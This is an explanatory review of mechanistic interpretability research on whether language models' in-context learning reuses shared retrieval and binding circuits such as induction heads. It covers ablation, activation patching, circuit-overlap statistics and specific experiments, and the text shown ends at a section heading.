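# Does in-context learning work by reusing the same retrieval and binding operations?

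## In-context learning and the parts of a transformer it uses

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or information in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well; after training they stay fixed. A short prompt with invented words shows the idea:

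> blick: red, dax: green, wug: blue, dax:

A competent model continues with "green". It cannot have learned the colour of a dax in training, because the pairing exists only in this prompt. It also doesn't keep the pairing for later prompts, even one that starts with "dax:".

The older alternative is fine-tuning, in which developers change a model's weights by training it further on examples of one task, typically thousands of them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew this contrast in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. They typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples in the prompt and did not change the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Given a definition of the made-up word "screeg" (to swing a sword at something) and some earlier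 made-up words with sample sentences, GPT-3 wrote a slightly awkward sentence containing "screeghed", a past tense that appeared nowhere in the prompt. On some other tasks, such as judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than guessing even with examples. Later models do far better, but an explanation of in-context learning still has to allow for tasks where it fails.

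Some researchers use the term "in-context learning" more broadly. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th word or word-piece of a text than the 50th. That measure covers every way earlier text helps a model predict later text, so a result based on it may not hold for a particular task.

### Tokens, the residual stream and MLP blocks

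A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the detailed work described below, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The largest models have vectors of tens of thousands of numbers.

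Each layer contains a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which are the model's components. Most later work adopts the description of how components interact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every component reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and whatever the components so far have added. What a component adds stays available to all later components unless one of them cancels it. Because a head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, different components can use different parts of the stream without interfering with each other. Addition also makes experiments possible, because a researcher can remove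 or swap one component's contribution and leave the others as they are.

In the version that Vaswani and colleagues used, an MLP block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position. $W_1$ expands it to a longer vector (four times as long in their model), the maximum sets negative entries to zero, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. The block applies this function to each position separately, so at the final "dax:" it has no direct access to the word "green" earlier in the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, so in-context learning requires them to carry information forward from the examples.

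### Attention: what a head matches and what it moves

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the stream with three matrices fixed in training. The formula from Vaswani and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

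At the last position of a prompt, the head multiplies the query with the key at every position, entry by entry, and sums the products. A large sum means a good match. The head divides each sum by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to get a score, which stops scores from growing merely because the vectors have many entries. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 4, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. In a language model, a mask gives positions after the query's a weight of zero, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

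The query describes what to look for, the key describes what a position can match on, and the value holds what the head will take from that position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the matching and the moving are separable. Given the contents of the stream, the query and key matrices alone determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices alone determine what it takes from there. In the invented-word prompt, a head could select the position of "green" because "dax" came just before it, and then copy "green". An earlier head must first have recorded at that position which word preceded it, and the two heads together form an induction circuit. Neither the selection nor the copying has to depend on which words are involved, so attention is a natural candidate for an operation that works on material the model has never seen.

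### Circuits and how researchers find them

A circuit is a small set of connected components that causes a particular behaviour. The standard example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-Inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the Name Mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The Name Mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output.

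Matching and moving are clearly separate in this circuit, because the S-Inhibition heads act on the queries of the Name Movers without changing how they copy. Wang and colleagues also tested the copying on its own by passing the vectors of various names through each Name Mover's value and output matrices. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with below 20% for an average head.

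**Ablating** a component means switching it off, for instance by setting its output to zero. A researcher might zero the output of a Name Mover head and check whether the model still answers "Mary". If performance collapses, the model needed that component for the task, at least when running normally. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average output, so Wang and colleagues instead replaced outputs with their average over similar sentences. Removing almost any component also does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared each ablation with the ablation of a random set of components of the same size and type, and counted only the extra damage.

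A null result from ablation is harder to interpret than a positive one. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the Name Mover heads at once, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that such compensation is usually partial, about 70% in one study they cite, so ablating an important component still tends to have a visible effect. Even so, a model may normally use a component that it can perform well without. Whatever the result, ablation also doesn't show what the component computes.

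**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with the one from another prompt, which changes the information in it without erasing it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example in which the researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one activation, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the original. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried the information about which landmark the prompt named.

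What activation patching tests depends on the direction of the swap. Patching an activation from the clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, into a run on the altered, or corrupted, prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that an activation can pass one test and fail the other. If component C needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks it. If C can work with correct input from either A or B, restoring one is sufficient, and corrupting just one has no effect.

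Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will find components that handle the politician's identity but miss any that determine that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need those equally. This is a problem when looking for general-purpose operations, which may well run identically on both prompts.

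Another gap concerns combinations. Suppose that patching head B shifts the logits by some amount. Would it shift them as much if an earlier head A had changed too? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, showed that patching one component at a time generally cannot settle this, and they measured the answer directly. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the gap between the two names' logits when A outputs $u$ and B outputs $v$, with 0 for a head's original output. The quantity

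$$T=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

is zero when B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, $T$ came to 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect in the median run, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. In this circuit, then, the separate effects nearly add up. The experiment fixed the Name Mover's output by hand, however, so it does not test how S-Inhibition heads change what a Name Mover writes, and it covers one connection in one small model.

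An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it, whereas path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to chosen connections. For example, replacing only what the S-Inhibition heads send to the queries of the Name Movers shifts attention back to "John". This method distinguishes a component that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another component. Researchers can also use it to search backwards through the model, finding the heads with the greatest direct effect on the logits, then the heads that most affect those, and so on towards the input. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applies this search to the larger GPT-2 Medium.

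*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through a network and described its limits. The method locates the parts that matter for a behaviour but doesn't show what they compute. Its results also may not hold beyond the prompts the researcher chose, since the same part of a network can behave quite differently on other text.

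Published circuits are therefore approximations of varying quality. When Wang and colleagues held every other head at its average output, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. But they also found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more or far less than it hurt the full model, which suggests that the circuit was incomplete. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so recent studies of larger models estimate its effects with faster methods. Different methods can find very different circuits. Li and Subramani applied two of them to the same tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion weights, and the two circuits for a given task shared on average only 23% of their combined components.

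### What fixed weights leave to explain

A prompt changes only a model's activations, so when the model succeeds on a new task, it uses operations that its weights could already carry out. The puzzle is why operations that training developed for other text also work on "dax: green", which training did not prepare the model for.

The examples in a prompt may only pick out an ability that the model already has. Brown and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020 and thought that it probably depends on the task. In their view, a model must have learned to translate during training, whereas using a newly defined nonsense word looks more like learning on the spot. Olsson and colleagues also call it controversial to say that a model learns a new ability from its prompt rather than locating an old one. Using invented words rules out a stored answer, but a model could still have dedicated machinery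 for each familiar kind of prompt, such as lists of pairs or translation.

The alternative is a small set of operations that do not depend on the task. The invented-word prompt appears to require two of them, retrieval and binding. Retrieval means finding earlier material by matching and then copying or using it at the current position, as when the model matches the second "dax" to the first. Binding means representing which value belongs to which item, so that the model calls the dax green and not red. According to the reuse claim, which Li and Subramani put forward briefly in 2026, in-context learning carries over to new tasks because the model applies the same retrieval and binding operations to them.

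## The claim, its premises and what would count as reuse

Li and Subramani made the reuse claim near the end of their paper, while discussing why circuits for different tasks share so many components. They suggest that training may give models reusable operations that support many behaviours, and that this might help models generalise. Their example is in-context learning, which "likely works because models can apply the same retrieval and binding operations" in new contexts. This is a conjecture, since their experiments compared circuits for six tasks and did not test whether sharing helps a model with a new task.

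They cite two works in support. In the first, Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads, the copying heads in induction circuits, may account for most in-context learning. They graded their evidence as strong and causal in small models without MLP blocks, but only medium and correlational in large models. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers widely cite one part of this evidence, the sharp drop in loss as induction heads form during training, to support the broad conclusion. The second work, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), is more recent and narrower. It showed that Llama-3.1-8B depends on induction circuits in one task that can be solved by copying word pairs, and left open whether more complex tasks need something else.

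Both works are about retrieval. Neither tests binding, so half of the claim has no direct support from the sources cited for it.

### Four premises

The claim bundles together several statements, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Models contain operations defined over matches and roles, not over particular content.
2. The same operations serve different tasks.
3. This sharing is why models succeed at new tasks.
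4. Models need little else to succeed at them.

Li and Subramani did not state the last premise. "Likely works because" could mean that sharing is one cause among several. But anyone who takes their sentence as the full explanation of in-context learning is relying on that premise.

One example of an operation defined over a match is "find the token that followed the earlier occurrence of this one". A role is a place in a relation, such as the item or its colour in "dax: green". Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads in these terms, with the same rule applying whatever the two tokens are, although some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. The premise would be false if the operations worked only on content resembling the training data. For example, heads that copy common names might fail on invented ones, or a model might have one set of heads for looking up names and another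 for colours.

If ablating the heads that do the retrieval in one task left a model's performance on other retrieval tasks unharmed, that would be evidence against different tasks sharing the operations. The researcher would also have to rule out that backup heads had taken over, as they did in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues think the heads that copy exact sequences also do looser matching, for example between a word and its translation. They give examples of heads doing both but say they cannot yet prove the mechanism in general.

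It is harder to show that sharing operations across tasks is what makes a model succeed at new ones. A model could share operations and succeed for some other reason, and longer training could well increase both sharing and accuracy. It would count against the premise if models that share operations equally differed greatly on new tasks, or if accuracy on new tasks stayed high after the shared operations were removed. The best positive evidence would come from varying the amount of sharing. For example, two models could be trained to do equally well on the training tasks, with only one using the same operations across them, and then compared on new tasks.

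The premise that little else is needed is the easiest to refute, because one kind of task that requires a further operation is enough. It also needs qualifying. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after pleasant remarks. In three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the position of its label. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them. This looks much like binding followed by retrieval. But the model must also recognise "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as a complaint, which it cannot do by looking anything up in the prompt. It also has heads that suppress the most recent label, and without them it is biased towards repeating that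 label. A fair version of the premise is therefore that models need little beyond retrieval, binding and their ordinary processing of language.

Even that may be too strong if a model must represent which task the examples demonstrate. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) separates the task type from the specific associations in the prompt. It reports transfer rates of 100% for the task type and 62% for the associations, which suggests that identifying the task is a separate part of the process.

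### What "the same operation" can mean

Two tasks can use the same operation in at least four senses.

The weakest is **the same behaviour**, meaning the same outputs for the same inputs. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms agree on any finite set of inputs. For example, a model could answer "dax:" by matching the word to its earlier occurrence, but if every test question were about the second pair in the list, it could give the same correct answers by always copying the second colour.

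**The same algorithm** means the same steps applied to the same kind of information, whichever parts of the model carry them out. Gao and Gao found the same steps in all three of their models, although the heads that performed them varied.

**The same components** means that the same attention heads and MLP blocks take part. This is what most studies of circuit overlap measure.

Two tasks use **the same subspace** if they represent something, such as which item the question is about, along the same directions within an activation. Directions matter because a component may use only part of the residual stream. If the tasks share a subspace, a researcher could copy that part of an activation from one task's prompt to the other's and change the answer in a predictable way.

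Different sets of components can implement the same algorithm within a single model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion weights) a pure copying task, in which "A B C D" appears once and the model must later complete "A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but the connections found for one frequency band also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million weights, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits, so much of the difference came from the search rather than the model. Finding different circuits therefore does not refute the idea that copying ignores content. To check that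 their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

Conversely, a single component can do different things for different tasks. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) analyses a toy transformer with three attention heads that solves two regression tasks. All three heads contribute to both tasks, so a comparison of components would show complete overlap, even though one head acts as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second. In language models, a head may also contain several units that attend to different things, and one unit may extend over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that about a quarter of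 the units it identified were spread across several heads.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether one task can use another's activations. Their tasks involved moving forwards or backwards through a cycle, such as the days of the week, the months or the musical notes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found a small circuit of MLP neurons for each of seven tasks, with little overlap between circuits. They then ran one task with another task's neurons switched off, and filled in those neurons' activations from the other task. This restored much more of the lost performance when both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction than when the steps differed, with a gap of 0.651 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. So the months circuit can supply something that the weekdays task uses, even though the two circuits share few neurons.

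However, Desai and Pendharkar counted only cases in which switching off the other task's neurons had a noticeable effect. In those cases, the model was already using neurons for the target task that the task's own circuit mostly left out, so the low overlap understated how much the two tasks share.

The reuse claim requires several tasks to use a single implementation, not just the same algorithm. If a model learned to look up names and colours separately, it could end up with two copies of one algorithm, and neither copy would explain why the model can look up something else. Supporting the claim therefore needs evidence about the components or subspaces the tasks use, as well as the steps they follow.

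### How new is a new task?

A "novel context" can differ from the prompt "blick: red, dax: green, wug: blue, dax:" in at least four ways.

- New tokens: other invented words replace "blick", "dax" and "wug".
- New wording: the prompt says "The dax is green" and asks what colour the dax is.
- A new combination of known steps: the prompt adds that green things go in the box and asks where the dax goes, so the model has to do one lookup and use the result in another.
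- A new rule: the examples show that the right answer is the colour of the next item in the list, so "dax" should give "blue".

Retrieval and binding most directly explain success with new tokens. They also explain success with new wording if the model recognises the same roles in a different sentence. A new combination requires the model to pass the output of one operation to another, which it may fail to do even if each operation works well separately. A new rule requires the model to infer the rule and then apply it, which may or may not consist only of looking things up.

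Performance can depend heavily on how novel the test is. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to apply two transformations to strings of letters. One moved each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other rotated the order of the letters. There are four ways to apply two transformations in a row, counting repeats. After training on three of them, a model got 0.01% of cases of the fourth fully right, compared with 100% for the combinations it had seen. The result shows that knowing the steps doesn't guarantee being able to combine them, though it concerns what models generalise from very narrow training data, not what a large model can pick up from a prompt.

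Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, got a much better result for new combinations. They trained a model with about a million weights on small Sudoku-like puzzles with varying rules, and conveyed the rules either in symbols or through two solved puzzles. On new combinations of familiar rules, accuracy was 99% with the symbols and 95% with the solved puzzles. On new rules whose parts had never occurred together in training, the model given symbols did worse than one told nothing about the rules, while the model given solved puzzles did better than that baseline.

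Even their "new" rules belonged to familiar types. For instance, the model might have to add 3 to every number in one row to get another row, after training on other offsets for that pair of rows and on the offset 3 for other pairs. A rule of a wholly new type would be a harder test. With large language models, nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody at all, knows everything in the training data, so it is difficult to be sure that a rule is new, even though it is easy to invent new words.

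### Measuring overlap and allowing for chance

The usual measure of circuit overlap is the Jaccard index. For circuits $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Two circuits will share some components by chance. If one has $m$ components and the other $n$, both chosen at random from the $N$ in the model, each of the $m$ components has probability $n/N$ of being in the other circuit, so the two will share about $mn/N$ components.

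Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 components and two circuits, one with 20 components and the other with 30. If the circuits were selected at random, they would share $20\times 30/100=6$ components on average. They would then cover 44 components between them, for a Jaccard index of $6/44\approx 0.14$. If they actually share 12, the index is $12/38\approx 0.32$. Random selection would produce an overlap at least that large only about 0.2% of the time, so this looks like good evidence of sharing.

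But suppose that 10 of the 100 components are MLP blocks and both circuits include all of them, perhaps because no task works without them. The circuits then contain 10 and 20 of the remaining 90 components, which are attention heads, and would share about $10\times 20/90\approx 2.2$ of these by chance. With the MLP blocks, the expected overlap is 12.2, so the 12 shared components are about what we would expect if the two tasks shared retrieval heads only by chance. The overlap therefore has to be compared with that of random circuits with the same mix of component types, and preferably the same distribution over layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares heads involved in sycophancy and lying, uses a baseline that takes layers into account.

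Small circuits in large models are much less likely to overlap by chance. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each of two tasks, completing the sentence about Mary and John and naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. In GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, the two lists shared five heads, whereas two random lists of ten would share about 0.14 on average. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the lists shared none, although heads that copy from the prompt seemed to play a part in both tasks.

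How researchers choose the heads can also create overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.666 between the top ten heads of a dense model and those of a model with 75% weight sparsity. However, many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule broke the ties. Breaking them at random sharply reduced the overlap.

We also shouldn't expect an index of 1 from tasks that work in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average Jaccard indices between 0.30 and 0.66 for circuits from variants of the same task, measured on the top 5% of connections. An index of 0.4 between two different tasks might therefore be about as high as the method can give.

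A direct check for reuse is to run one task with only the other task's circuit intact. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this in GPT-2 small. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. Across all task pairs, overlap and recovery were strongly correlated, mainly because very low and very high overlaps were informative. Moderate overlaps, the ones we would most like to interpret, were a poor guide to whether one circuit could perform the other's task.

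### Three rival hypotheses

At least three hypotheses could explain what researchers find when they compare tasks.

The reuse claim requires **shared retrieval and binding**, meaning that tasks share components because they all need these two operations. Under **general infrastructure**, the shared components do work that every task needs, whether or not it involves the prompt's examples. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks in their circuits do this kind of work, and that they might store knowledge or convert tokens into a more useful form. Under **dedicated machinery**, each task or family of tasks has its own components or representations, and the model can do new tasks when they resemble one it already has machinery for.

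| Hypothesis | Ablating one task's circuit | Circuit overlap | Moving vectors between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared retrieval and binding | Harms other tasks that rely on the prompt much more than tasks that don't | Above chance among tasks that rely on the prompt, in components with the same role | Changes the answer in a specific way, such as redirecting the lookup to another item |
| General infrastructure | Harms nearly all tasks to a similar degree | High for related and unrelated tasks alike | Has no specific effect, or does general damage |
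| Dedicated machinery | Harms mainly that task or its family | Near chance between families | Works within a family but not between families |

The first two hypotheses both predict high overlap between retrieval tasks, so comparing only such tasks can't tell them apart. An experiment also needs control tasks that don't depend on examples in the prompt, such as completing "The capital of France is". This control is imperfect, because attention still has to carry information about France to the last position.

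Low overlap between the connections found for two tasks is weaker evidence of dedicated machinery than it seems. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that two sets of connections with little in common can each preserve a model's full accuracy on a task if they contribute nearly the same thing to the model's output. A search could therefore return a different set for each of two tasks even if the model uses both sets for both.

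It also matters that researchers select components on one task and test those same components on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated the same heads on questions about which of two states more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Selecting new heads for the second task would have shown only that some heads matter there too. The result shows that the same heads matter in both tasks, but not that they carry the same vectors, because the patching tests on the report questions took replacement activations from other report prompts rather than from repeated-symbol prompts.

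The three hypotheses can also hold for different parts of one model. MLP blocks might be infrastructure, while some attention heads do retrieval for many tasks and others serve only one task. The reuse claim requires shared retrieval and binding operations to account for much of the success on new tasks, but not every component has to be shared.

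## Retrieval: finding and copying earlier material by matching

Of the two operations in the reuse claim, researchers understand retrieval better. Its simplest form is the induction circuit.

### The induction circuit step by step

Take a sequence of six invented words, and suppose for now that each is a single token:

> fep wug dax tiv lorp dax

If the pattern repeats, the next word is "tiv". A single attention head can't predict this. At the last position, it scores position 4 by comparing a query computed from "dax" with a key computed from "tiv", and neither vector encodes that "dax" came just before "tiv".

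A head in an earlier layer supplies that fact. At every position, the **previous-token head** attends to the position before it and adds a copy of that token's information to the residual stream. Each position after the first then holds information about two tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | fep | wug | dax | tiv | lorp | dax |
| Token before it | – | fep | wug | dax | tiv | lorp |

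The **induction head** is in a later layer. At position 6, it forms its query from the position's own token, "dax", and compares this with the bottom row of the table. Only position 4 matches, so most of the attention goes there. The value and output matrices then raise the logit of position 4's own token, "tiv", at the end of the sequence.

The rule works for tokens that never occurred together in training because the weights store a way of comparing tokens, not a list of pairs. Write $x_j$ for the vector of the token at position $j$, and let $P$ be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to what it copies. After that head has acted, the stream at position $j$ contains $x_j+Px_{j-1}$. For a current token with vector $x$, the induction head's score for position $j$, before scaling, is

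$$(W_Qx)^{T}W_K(x_j+Px_{j-1})=x^{T}W_Q^{T}W_Kx_j+x^{T}Mx_{j-1},\qquad M=W_Q^{T}W_KP$$

An induction head needs the first term to be small and $M$ to behave like a positive multiple of the identity matrix. The score is then roughly proportional to the dot product of $x$ and $x_{j-1}$, which is large when the two tokens are the same. Training may have shaped $M$ on common names and phrases, but $M$ will match "dax" with "dax" just as well if "dax" has a distinctive vector. Olsson and colleagues found matrices of this kind for both matching and copying in the small models they analyzed.

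In real prompts, matching on a single token can retrieve the wrong material. A model usually splits an invented word into several tokens, so "dax" might become "d" and "ax", and the final "ax" would also match the end of "wax". In the prompt "dax: green, wug: blue, dax:", the last token is a colon, and a head that matched only on the colon would retrieve every colour in the list, so the model has to match on "dax" as well. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads can do this if earlier heads bring forward information about more than one preceding token.

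A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of what they call "pointer arithmetic". At the last position, the earlier head finds the first "dax" and copies its position number, 3. The induction head shifts this number to 4 and attends there. The earlier head therefore compares the two occurrences of "dax", and the induction head uses only the position number.

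### What the 2022 evidence covered

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, the head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. They looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, and asked whether these heads account for most in-context learning, in the broad sense of predicting late tokens better than early ones.

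Their causal evidence comes from models of at most six layers. In those without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared when they switched off the induction heads. They also ablated small models with MLP blocks, but considered the results only suggestive about whether induction heads were the main mechanism. They did not ablate the larger models, which would have taken much more compute.

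In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key at the previous position, in a proportion the head learned in training. This replaces the previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models made the large gain in in-context learning that normally only deeper models make, and two-layer models made it earlier in training.

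For large models, the evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is mainly timing and analogy. In-context learning improved abruptly during the same early stretch of training in which induction heads formed. The alternative the paper describes as most compelling is that other heads that build on the output of earlier heads might form at the same time and, in models above some size, could together matter more than the induction heads.

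Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied the same stretch of training in Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. They replaced every attention head with its average behaviour over a large body of text. Early in training, this did not increase the loss on real text, so attention was adding little that depended on the particular prompt. The averaged model began to have a higher loss than the original around the time that induction appeared. This fits a central role for induction heads, but like the earlier timing evidence, it doesn't separate them from whatever else develops then.

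Literal copying cannot account for most of what large models do with a prompt, so the case for large models depends on the looser, "fuzzy" matching that Olsson and colleagues think induction heads also do. If the prompt contains A\* followed by B\*, and the current token A resembles A\*, the head promotes a token B that resembles B\*. They gave examples of individual heads from their largest model. One head that passed the random-sequence test also attended to the corresponding word when the same text appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on short lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, with a number as the template's label. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". It put about 65% of its attention on lines that followed the same template, compared with the 25% or so expected if it spread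 its attention evenly over the four templates.

These examples make the fuzzy reading plausible, though Olsson and colleagues chose them by hand. The translation head scored only 0.20 on their copying test, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. They guessed that later layers had to process the translation head's output before it became a prediction. If so, the head does only part of the retrieval.

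### Random walks on a grid of words

The fullest recent test of induction circuits in a larger model uses a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They placed 16 unrelated words, including "apple", "bird" and "math", on a 4 by 4 grid and generated text by walking at random from each word to one directly beside, above or below it. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list of words, and its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours. An even spread over the 16 words would score about 19%. When Arditi repeated the experiment, the model reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words.

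Park and colleagues also averaged the late-layer activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The 16 points formed an irregular grid, with neighbouring words side by side. To measure the fit, they used the Dirichlet energy

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first reorganises its representations to fit the grid, and that this is what allows it to predict valid next words.

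They considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours from earlier in the walk, and rejected it. A copier would succeed whenever the current word had already occurred, which for $n$ words and a context of length $l$ they estimated to have probability

$$p=1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

With 16 distinct words, the formula gives 96% after 50 words, far ahead of the model. But the formula describes a perfect copier that needs to see each word once (they also tried a version that needs to see it twice). The model's slower progress rules out a perfect copier but not an imperfect one.

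Arditi argued that the copier is an induction circuit. Two consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so predicting a word that followed the current one earlier always gives a valid step. To test this, Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random tokens, then zeroed the outputs of the top heads. Removing the top 4 induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.60, and removing the top 32 cut it to 0.40. Removing the top 2 previous-token heads cut it to below 0.60, and removing the top 32 cut it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

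The plot kept its grid shape when 32 induction heads were removed, but not when 32 previous-token heads were removed. Arditi's explanation is that previous-token heads create the shape as a by-product. Each time "math" occurs, these heads add information about the word before it, which is always one of its neighbours on the grid. Averaged over many occurrences, the activation for "math" becomes a mixture of "math" and its neighbours.

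A toy model shows that mixing is enough. Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ of 4,096 numbers and mixed in its neighbours once:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. A plot of the random vectors had no structure, while a plot of the mixed vectors showed a clear grid. The reason is that long random vectors are nearly at right angles, so two mixed vectors are similar only as far as they share ingredients. Suppose that every $e_i$ has length 1. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid each contain a quarter of the other, which gives a dot product of about 0.5. Two middle words on a diagonal share two neighbours, for a dot product of 0.125. Words in opposite corners share nothing, so theirs is about 0. Similarity thus declines with distance on the grid, even though nothing has worked out the layout.

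Arditi listed several limits. Real heads transform what they copy, and a single head has too few dimensions to copy a whole vector unchanged. Mixing also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Removing the top 32 induction heads makes predictions worse while the grid shape survives, so the shape is not sufficient for good predictions. The model may still use it, though. Accuracy after the removal is still 0.40, about twice what an even spread would give, so those heads are not the whole mechanism.

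### Is the grid only a by-product?

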